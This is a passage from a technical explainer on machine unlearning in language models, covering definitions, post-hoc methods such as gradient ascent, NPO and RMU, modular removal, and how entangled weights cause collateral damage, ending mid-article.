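# Unlearning by changing weights and unlearning by removing modules: what each leaves behind

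## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain data or a certain subject. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work addressed a legal problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, but the company may already have trained a model on it. Researchers working on large language models now also discuss unlearning copyrighted novels, toxic language, or knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

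A trained model has no equivalent of a database row that can be deleted with one command. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find where a single document is stored in a model and delete it. This is because of how models are trained.

### Weights, training and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The loss measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. For a single token, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a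 probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

The gradient gives each weight a slope, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves every weight a little against its slope, and the next batch of text moves the same weights again. After billions of tokens, the weights carry the sum of these changes, with no record of which text caused which change. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset after the main training run (pretraining).

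Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical blocks. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each block adds its output to these numbers. A block has an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, while the MLP works within a single token's stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings the features for "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and the MLP combines them with the features for "Bridge" into a feature for the bridge itself.

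What matters for unlearning is that the contributions add up. Leaving aside variants, an MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where each $j$ is one hidden unit with its own incoming weights $w_j$, its own outgoing weights $v_j$ and a fixed simple function $\sigma$. Setting one unit's weights to zero deletes one term of the sum and leaves the other terms of that layer as they were. Attention heads also write additively into the stream, which is why *Weight Patching* (2026) treats heads and hidden units alike as basic components. Researchers call this zeroing ablation. In one of their models Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, marked out one attention head of 32 and 64 hidden units of 2,048 in every block for the knowledge they meant to delete.

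Deleting part of a model is easy, but in an ordinary model that part rarely corresponds to anything a person would want removed. A transformer has to represent far more concepts than it has hidden units, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the concepts as spread across the network as a result.

### The retrained reference

Call the full training data $D$. The forget set $F$ is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else. The natural standard for success is the retrained reference, which is the model the developer would have obtained by training from scratch on $R$ alone. Training from scratch has to include pretraining. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) recovered much of the supposedly absent information even from retrained models, because the retraining had not removed what they learned in an earlier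 pretraining stage.

Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the batches), so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state them compactly. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution of retrained ones. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. One common way to measure that distance, borrowed from differential privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible models that

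$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the unlearned model $\Theta'$ and the retrained model $\Theta_R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome may be more than about 10% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Exact unlearning is possible without retraining everything, if the developer plans for it. The best-known method, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains a separate submodel on each and combines their predictions. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the submodels whose shards held the examples to be forgotten. With 20 equal shards and all the examples in one, this takes a twentieth of the work. But *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that exact methods typically need their own training procedure and so do not apply to large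 models that already exist. Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of a model that nobody can make compatible after training. Nearly all approximate methods with proofs are for classifiers and other supervised models, and do not carry over directly to text generators.

A trained model's weights do not always determine what the model should be after deletion, and no editing method can overcome this limit. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies deletion algorithms that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. It shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models once the same examples are removed. For example, if the "model" is the largest number in its training data, the datasets {3, 9} and {7, 9} both give 9. After the 9 is deleted, the first should give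 3 and the second 7, but nothing in the trained model shows which dataset it came from. How often this problem occurs depends on the learning method.

### Removing a source and removing a subject

So far the forget set has been a specific collection of documents. Much of the safety literature is instead about producing a model that lacks a whole capability, such as virology. Papers often conflate these two aims, although they have different reference models.

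*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the example of a New York Times investigation into corporate environmental violations. If the newspaper demands the article's removal, the model should lose the names of whistleblowers that only this article printed. Suppose the article also says that factories need a permit before they discharge waste into a river, as hundreds of other documents do. The model should keep that fact, because a model retrained without the article would have learned it elsewhere. If the aim were instead to remove environmental regulation as a subject, the permit rule would have to go too, wherever the model had learned it, so an edit that achieved the first aim would fail.

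Ghosal and colleagues tested models trained on Wikipedia and sorted facts into three kinds. Shared facts are stated in several articles. Unique facts are stated in only one, and a model retrained without that article gets them wrong. Inferred facts fall between the two, because they are also stated in only one article but the retrained model still gets them right. Removing a source should remove only the unique facts.

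Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define the difference formally. Let $F^{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the training set $D$ that show some concept or behaviour, and let the forget set $F$ be a sample of them. The target of source removal is a model trained on $D \setminus F$, and the target of capability removal is a model trained on $D \setminus F^{\text{full}}$. In their illustration, the forget set contains two circles and a star. After source removal, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the training data, but it misclassifies the star because stars are rare. After removal of the concept "circle or star", it misclassifies all three.

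The difference between source removal and capability removal depends on how much the model memorised. Feldman's memorisation score for a training example is the probability that the model predicts its label correctly when trained with it, minus that probability when trained without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high because no model would predict "chair" without having seen that example. An ordinary cat scores near zero. If a forget set contains only low-scoring examples that also contribute little to predictions on anything else, source removal requires no change to the model, while capability removal would require a large one. The difference mattered in experiments by Goel and others on corrupted training data, cited by Triantafillou and colleagues, in which methods built for source removal failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted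 examples.

Source removal can also require removing general abilities that the model gained from the source. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission. If those traces made the model better at mathematics in general, a faithful removal must undo that improvement to whatever extent the retrained reference would lack it, not just make the model fail on the original problems.

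Capability removal has a less clearly defined target, because somebody has to decide where the subject ends. For example, they must decide whether forgetting bomb-making includes forgetting the relevant chemistry. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with Spiderman, since a developer might find every copyrighted image and still leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes. For very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there may be no natural $F^{\text{full}}$.

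Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues, in a paper from the same year, call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of concepts. When a paper uses "unlearning" without defining it, readers have to check the reference model to find out which problem the paper addresses.

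### Suppression and removal

Whichever aim a developer has, they can appear to reach it through suppression, where the model stops showing knowledge that its weights still hold, or through removal, where the weights no longer hold it. Residue is whatever makes an unlearned model differ from the retrained reference in the knowledge it still holds or in how fast it relearns.

The usual test is to ask the model questions about the forgotten material and count the correct answers. This can't distinguish suppression from removal, since both produce wrong answers. Doshi and Stickland (2024) report an especially clear case in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* Before unlearning, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 71% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. After one unlearning method, it scored 3%, far below the 25% or so that a model with no knowledge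 of biology would get by guessing. Most of the time the model failed to name any of the options, but when it did name one, it was right 59% of the time. Doshi and Stickland concluded that the method had taught the model a filter, and further training on unrelated web text restored the old scores.

A score of 25% would not have shown that the knowledge was gone either, because a model may answer at random when it lacks the knowledge or when an edit has scrambled its replies on the topic. For source removal, a low score can even be a bad sign. The retrained reference may answer some questions about the forget set correctly, from other documents or by inference, and a model that fails all of them has moved away from the reference.

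Outputs can mislead in this way because they depend on only part of what goes on inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates the layers that produce internal representations from the stage that turns those representations into words. It shows that the words can contain almost no information about a secret while the representations still contain it, because changes to the output stage leave the earlier layers untouched. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, describe a more everyday case in models that accept both text and images. A model may fail to answer a question that identifies a person by name but still answer it when shown the person's photograph.

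Definitions of erasure differ. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger elicits it, and acknowledges that light fine-tuning may restore some of it. By the stricter definition above, knowledge that can be restored this way was only suppressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, requires equivalence to retraining and finds no existing method that reliably achieves it.

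Researchers look for residue with a relearning test, which measures how much further training a model needs to regain what it lost. Relearning alone is weak evidence of residue, because a model that never saw any virology can also learn it, so researchers compare the result with the reference. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, fine-tune every model they compare on the same small sample, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments. They expect that with much more data, even a model trained without the subject would partly learn it.

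### Changing the weights, preparing a part, or leaving the data out

Post-hoc unlearning changes the weights of a model whose training did not prepare for it. The developer collects a forget set (or a stand-in, if the original training data are unavailable) and usually some retain data, then trains the model a little further so that its performance drops on the forget set but holds on the retain data. This works on any model whose weights one can change, and it takes little compute. Doshi and Stickland needed between 20 minutes and an hour on a single graphics processor for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But all the model's other knowledge uses the same weights.

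The other strategy is to train the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a module, a set of weights that can later be switched off or deleted as a unit. The developer marks out this module before or during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this for virology, using 80 hidden units in each of a transformer's first eight layers. Roland and colleagues give each of several subjects its own module, and Ghosal and colleagues give each source its own set of units, drawn from a common pool. Removal then takes no further training, but someone has to choose what should be removable before the training run, so the strategy doesn't help with models that already exist. If the module is switched off but its weights aren't zeroed, anyone who holds the model file still has the knowledge.

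The third option is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted data out before training. A perfect filter would produce the retrained reference, which is why the experiments on modules use filtered models for comparison. Real filters miss some unwanted data and remove some data that should stay. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. Any unwanted text the filter misses still trains the shared weights. A filtered model also has one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants to offer five different combinations has to train five models.

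## How do unlearning methods change the weights?

Post-hoc unlearning is mostly fine-tuning with an unusual loss. The methods differ in the loss they use and in which weights the developer lets change. In the formulas below, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\theta_0$ for their values before unlearning, and $\mathrm{CE}(\theta; F)$ for the average next-token loss on the forget set $F$.

### Gradient ascent

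Training lowered the loss on the forget set by moving the weights against its slope. Gradient ascent moves them the other way. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CE}(\theta_t; F),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Every weight can move. The loss rewards a low probability for the token that really came next in the forget text, and it puts no condition on what the model predicts instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the idea as an approximate reversal of training. The approximation is rough, because the model learned the forget set mixed in with everything else, at weights it no longer has.

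Ascent on its own quickly ruins the model, so developers usually add a term for the retain set. The combination goes by the name of gradient difference:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathrm{CE}(\theta; R) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\theta; F).$$

Some versions replace the first term with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on retain text have moved from the original model's. LLMU, one of the two methods that Doshi and Stickland tested, has this form. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices that add to them. Updating only some layers also limits the edit. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) reports runs of gradient difference that updated only the three quarters of layers with the highest importance scores. On average, the resulting models forgot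 somewhat better and kept slightly more general ability, and the runs were about 1.9 times as fast.

The main problem with the ascent term is that it has no lower bound. The loss on a token, $-\log p$, grows without limit as the token's probability $p$ approaches zero, so the total can always fall further. With $\lambda = 1$, raising the forget loss from 5 to 15 lowers the total as long as the retain loss rises by less than 10.

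Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the scores of all the other tokens stay fixed, an ascent step with learning rate 1 lowers the right token's score by exactly $1 - p$, where $p$ is that token's probability before the step. If the token starts at $p = 0.5$, its score drops by 0.5 and its probability falls to 0.38. If it starts at $p = 0.01$, its score drops by 0.99 and its probability falls to 0.0037. The score therefore drops nearly twice as much when the model was already very unlikely to predict the token.

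Zhang and colleagues trace the failure of gradient ascent to this constant push, which keeps driving the weights away at a steady speed long after the forgetting is done. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, reach the same diagnosis by writing the slope of $\log p$ as $\frac{1}{p}\nabla_\theta p$. In the example above, the slope of $p$ shrinks as $p$ falls, but the factor $1/p$ cancels the shrinkage, so the push does not weaken.

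Both groups worked with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles, each with 20 question-answer pairs. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the profiles and then try to remove some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers can therefore make a reference model that never saw the forgotten profiles by repeating only the fine-tuning, without those profiles. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this reference. Zhang and colleagues count the forgetting as meaningful when the p-value is above 0.05.

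When gradient ascent was used to remove 1% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically, with or without a retain loss. This is called catastrophic collapse. Utility (TOFU's measure of general performance) drops towards zero and the model writes gibberish. Wang and colleagues added a KL penalty, but utility was still zero in both models they tested when they removed 5% of the authors. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) cites evidence that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates even with a retain term.

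Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, could use a principled rule because they had also trained a model on filtered data. They stopped each run once its forget loss rose slightly above that model's. Developers who use unlearning to avoid retraining usually have no such model.

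### Weighted gradient ascent

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues proposed, multiplies each token's term by a power of its own probability:

$$L_{\text{WGA}}(\theta) = \mathrm{CE}(\theta; R) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[p^{\alpha} \log p\right].$$

Wybitul and colleagues use this form with a retain loss, while Wang and colleagues paired the same forget term with a KL penalty. All the weights can still move, and the loss still falls as the model gives forget text lower probability, but tokens the model has already stopped predicting now have little effect on the update. If we treat the weight $p^\alpha$ as a constant when computing the gradient, the size of the gradient on a token's score becomes $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. For $\alpha = 5$, this is largest at a probability of about 0.83 and close to zero below 0.1. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as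 a kind of early stopping.

Wang and colleagues' method worked well by their main measure. When a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had to forget 5% of the authors, its utility was 0.64, compared with 0.63 before unlearning and zero under plain ascent. Extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of a text to complete the rest, fell from 0.77 to 0.005 on the forget set. But on the test against the retrained reference, this model scored as further from the reference than the collapsed model produced by plain ascent. Wang and colleagues aimed to erase as much as possible rather than match the reference, and they leave open which goal suits language models better.

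Papers also use the name WGA for quite different values of $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues set it to 5 or 7, while Wybitul and colleagues set it to 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a token whose probability has fallen to 0.01 keeps a weight of 0.63, so the method behaves much like plain ascent. The model's protection then comes from the 50-step limit and the stopping rule.

### Negative preference optimisation

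Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from a technique for teaching models to prefer some answers over others. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and rewards the model for making the first more likely relative to the second. In unlearning there is a rejected answer (the one in the forget set) but no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the preferred half of the formula, which leaves

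$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $y$ is the whole answer to the question $x$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss depends on the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before unlearning, and a smaller ratio gives a lower loss. As the ratio approaches zero, the logarithm approaches $\log 1 = 0$, so the loss has a lower bound, and there is less and less to gain from reducing the answer's probability further.

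The slope of this loss is the slope of plain ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\theta_0}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $p_\theta = p_{\theta_0}$, so $W = 1$ and NPO takes the same first step as gradient ascent. In the earlier example of a single token that began at 0.5, with $\beta = 1$, $W$ has fallen to $0.02/0.51 = 0.039$ by the time the token's probability reaches 0.01. An NPO step with learning rate 1 then lowers the token's score by $0.039 \times 0.99$, or about 0.039, and its probability goes from 0.01 to 0.0096. The same step of gradient ascent took it to 0.0037.

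The push on the token's score at different stages of forgetting, for a token that started at 0.5:

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | WGA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | WGA, $\alpha = 5$ | NPO, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.000009 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.62 | almost 0 | 0.039 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | almost 0 | 0.004 |

These figures hold for plain gradient steps. The TOFU experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the absolute size of the forget term's gradient matters less than its size relative to the retain term's. The retain term gradually comes to dominate the update under NPO, but never does under plain ascent.

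Zhang and colleagues also proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler model than a transformer, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point by a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds about as much distance as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The weights still drift without limit, but far more slowly. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

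The choice of $\beta$ matters more than the single-token example suggests, because the ratio is computed over the whole answer. If an answer has 50 tokens and each becomes 10% less likely, the ratio is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.005. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to 0.01, even though the model still predicts every token almost as well as before. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Wang and colleagues used on TOFU, the weight is 0.13. They also tried computing the weight separately for each token, which gave better results than the original version on most of their measures.

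NPO's results vary between experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 10% of the authors to forget, NPO plus a retain loss was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving utility. With a larger weight on the retain loss, they could remove 90% of the authors. Their models also gave fluent but false answers to questions about the forgotten authors, roughly as a model that never saw the profiles would. Wang and colleagues ran NPO on the same task with a KL penalty and half as many passes over the data. Their Llama 2 model's forget quality ended up several orders of magnitude below 0.05, and its utility fell from 0.63 to 0.51. NPO's floor prevents the runaway, but getting a good result still takes careful tuning.

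The floor is also in the wrong place for matching a retrained reference. Suppose the reference would give our token a probability of 0.2 because the answer is partly guessable. When the unlearned model reaches 0.2, NPO with $\beta = 1$ still lowers the token's score by 0.46 per step, almost as much as at the start. The formula uses the original model's probability but not the reference's, which the developer doesn't know.

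### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's outputs and works on its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activations at one chosen layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The loss is

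$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2.$$

The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction, which the developer draws once and keeps for the whole run. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$. The first term pushes activations on forget text toward this target, whatever the text is about, and the second term pushes activations on retain text toward their values in the original model.

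The developer computes the loss at layer $\ell$ and updates only that layer and the two before it, so few weights change. Wybitul and colleagues restricted the update further, to the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7 in a model with 16 layers. These hold about a tenth of the model's 254 million weights, calculated from the dimensions they give. Unlearning leaves the rest, including all the attention heads, unchanged.

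According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the method works because later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 64% to 31% (guessing gives 25%), and accuracy on a general exam only from 58% to 57%. The forget set contained biology papers but none of the test questions, so the disruption carried over to text the method had not trained on. General Wikipedia text worked better as the retain set than harmless biology, which tended to reteach the model the forgotten material. With a general retain set, the second term does little to protect ordinary biology.

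RMU is sensitive to its settings. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that the forget term fails to converge when the activations are already longer than $c$, which makes the method less effective in middle and late layers. Adaptive RMU, a variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), therefore sets the target's length to a multiple of the length of the same text's activations in the original model. Wang and colleagues, however, got better results from a middle layer than from an early or late one. Probably no rule about the best layer holds across models and values of $c$.

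### Entropy maximisation

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the right token without saying where that probability should go. Entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) specifies the whole distribution. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k.$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has the same share. Roland and colleagues, who used MaxEnt as their example of post-hoc unlearning, describe a loss that one can write as

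$$L_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[H(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\theta; R).$$

The loss rewards complete uncertainty on forget text and normal prediction on retain text, and it does not confine the change to particular layers. Each combination of subjects to be removed needed its own 2,000-step run, its own search for a value of $\lambda$ between 50 and 600, and its own edited copy of the model.

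Like NPO's loss, MaxEnt's loss has a lower bound. The tokeniser in those experiments had 50,304 tokens, so the most uncertain model possible gives each a probability of 1 in 50,304, which corresponds to a next-token loss of about 10.8. At that point the slope of the entropy is zero, so maximising it no longer changes the weights. No model trained on ordinary English would be this uncertain about a virology paper. A retrained reference would lack the virology but would still have learned that "in the" often precedes a noun. A model that reached MaxEnt's optimum would therefore be far more uncertain about the forget text than the reference, and the developer has to rely on $\lambda$ and the number of steps to keep it from getting there.

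### Weight divergence regularisation

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed weight divergence regularisation (WDR) in 2025. Its loss doesn't mention the forget set at all. As Wybitul and colleagues state it,

$$L_{\text{WDR}}(\theta) = \mathrm{CE}(\theta; R) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of weights. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on retain data. The second rewards distance from the original weights, averaged over the whole model, and every weight takes part.

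This probably makes a model forget particular knowledge because the retain loss preserves whatever the model needs for retain text, while the distance term changes the weights in ways the retain loss doesn't prevent. Those changes overwrite knowledge that only the forget text would have preserved. To the extent that the forgotten subject uses the same weights as the retained ones, the retain loss protects it too.

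The distance term also has no lower bound. Its gradient over all the weights has the same norm however far the model has moved, and it always pushes the weights further from $\theta_0$ in the direction they have already moved. At the start the weights have not moved, so the first steps on retain data set the direction, and the distance term then amplifies movement along it. Wybitul and colleagues used learning rates eight times as high as for WGA, ran at most 100 steps, and checked the loss on forget text only to decide when to stop.

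### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. To unlearn with one, the developer first trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, which takes its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_F$, and then moves the original the same way in reverse:

$$\tau = \theta_F - \theta_0, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\,\tau.$$

The method changes each weight in proportion to how far fine-tuning moved it. It uses only the ordinary training loss, which falls as the copy gets better at predicting the forget text.

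If the fine-tuning consists of a single plain gradient step, subtracting its task vector is identical to a step of gradient ascent. Over many steps, the two methods differ. The fine-tuned copy's loss has a lower bound, so its weights converge instead of diverging, and the developer can try several values of $\lambda$ afterwards without training again. The method assumes that moving the weights opposite to the direction that teaches the model more about a subject will make it lose what it already knows, which isn't guaranteed. The copy also learns the style and vocabulary of the forget text, so the subtraction removes those along with the facts.

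### What the losses measure

Gradient ascent, WGA, NPO and MaxEnt use losses computed from the probabilities the model outputs on forget text. RMU's loss is computed from the model's activations at one layer. Training can lower any of these losses without erasing what the model knows. For example, a few hidden units could learn to respond to biology text by adding a vector to the residual stream large enough to outweigh everything else in it. The correct tokens would become improbable, and a suitable vector could make the activations match RMU's target or make the predictions uniform, even though the weights that store the biology knowledge had not changed.

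RMU changes weights in only three layers, so most of the model's weights stay the same. Any knowledge in the other layers is still there, and the edit can only prevent the model from reaching or using it. This fits Doshi and Stickland's conclusion that RMU and LLMU both teach the model a filter.

Gradient ascent changes all the layers. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each layer's update changes the model's performance by multiplying the gradient of the unlearning loss by the gradient of the ordinary loss, layer by layer. Among the transformer blocks, the early ones had by far the largest effects. The final layer, which only turns the residual stream into token scores, also had a large effect that did not shrink during the run. Wang and colleagues suspect that it was rescaling the scores, which would keep raising the forget loss without changing any knowledge stored in earlier layers.

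They also tested a method that trains the model to give new answers to the forget questions. Its loss again scores the model's outputs, so a model can reach a low loss by learning the new answers while keeping the old ones. After this training on 5% of the authors, extraction strength for the original answers on Llama 2 was 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.77 before unlearning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the probability a model gives a text can be a misleading measure of what its weights contain.

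WDR is a partial exception because it scores the weights themselves. If an edit leaves the weights close to their original values $\theta_0$, a small further change might restore the lost knowledge, and WDR makes the required change larger. But distance is only a proxy for lost knowledge. In the MLP formula, each hidden unit contributes one term to a sum, so swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the layer's function unchanged. Shuffling all the units this way would move the weights far from $\theta_0$ and earn a large reward from the distance term without removing any knowledge. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a shuffle, but it can also increase the distance by moving weights that have nothing to do with the forget set.

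## Why is knowledge entangled in the weights, and what does that do to unlearning?

Most of these losses need a retain term because an edit aimed at one subject also changes a model's answers on others. The usual explanation is that the knowledge a developer wants to remove is entangled with knowledge the model should keep, meaning that the two share weights or internal representations. Unintended removal of the knowledge it should keep is called collateral damage. Interpretability researchers had long assumed that more entanglement means more collateral damage, but Wybitul and colleagues report that nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment before theirs, in September 2026.

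### Why training mixes knowledge

Each training step can change every weight, so training on a virology paper changes the same weights as training on a recipe. If a weight that helps with virology can also help with botany or grammar, the trained model will use it for all of them.

Networks also share weights because their capacity is limited. Researchers often describe a network's internal state as a combination of features, such as "this text is in Hebrew", each with its own direction in the space of activations. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

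Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them by using overlapping directions.

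When features overlap, a reading of one picks up some of the others. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength appears at 31% strength in each neighbour's reading. A network can remove a false reading this small by subtracting a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Overlap causes problems mainly when the overlapping features occur together, which is uncommon if each is rare. Two independent features that each occur in 5% of inputs coincide in one input out of 400. Most facts are relevant to far less than 5% of texts, so a language model could benefit a lot from superposition. However, Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

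The weights become shared too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, that if two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between them must also be in superposition. In their simplest example, a network has to double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It puts them in opposite directions, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. Setting that weight to zero would delete both computations.

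The same reasoning applies to people and places. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats two entities as superposed if their internal representations align closely enough in at least one layer. An update that changes one entity's representation then shifts the other's too, even if nobody asked for the second entity to be forgotten.

### A model with two weights

The consequences for unlearning already appear in a model with two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, that answers an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ with

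$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

The model has to learn two facts. Fact A has input (1, 0), fact B has input (0.6, 0.8), and the correct answer to both is 1. Both inputs have length 1, and their overlap is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. An overlap of 0 would mean the inputs were at right angles, and an overlap of 1 would mean they were identical.

Training on both facts together gives the weights (1, 0.5). Fact A requires $w_1 = 1$, and fact B then requires $0.6 + 0.8\,w_2 = 1$, so $w_2 = 0.5$. $w_1$ therefore contributes the whole answer to A and 0.6 of the answer to B.

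Now suppose the developer makes the model forget A by pushing its answer to A toward 0. The gradient of that answer with respect to the weights is A's own input, so gradient steps move the weights along (1, 0) until they reach (0, 0.5). The answer to B drops from 1 to $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. This drop of 0.6 equals the overlap between the two inputs.

A retain term can prevent this. If A must give 0 and B must still give 1, then $w_1 = 0$ and $0.8\,w_2 = 1$, so the weights become (0, 1.25). This protected edit moves the weights a distance of 1.25, compared with 1 for the unprotected edit. For two inputs of length 1 with overlap $\rho$, the protected edit has length $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With an overlap of 0.99 it would be about 7.1, and with an overlap of exactly 1 or −1 no edit could remove A and keep B.

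The longer edit can damage knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover. Suppose the jointly trained weights also give the correct answer, 0.5, for a fact C with input (0, 1). The unprotected edit doesn't change this answer because C's input is at right angles to A's, but protecting B raises it to 1.25.

Adding C to the retain set doesn't solve the problem either. The only weights that answer both B and C correctly are (1, 0.5), and these also answer A correctly. A model trained only on B and C would therefore get A right. A would then count as an inferred fact, and removing the source of A should change nothing.

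### The edit can overshoot the retrained reference

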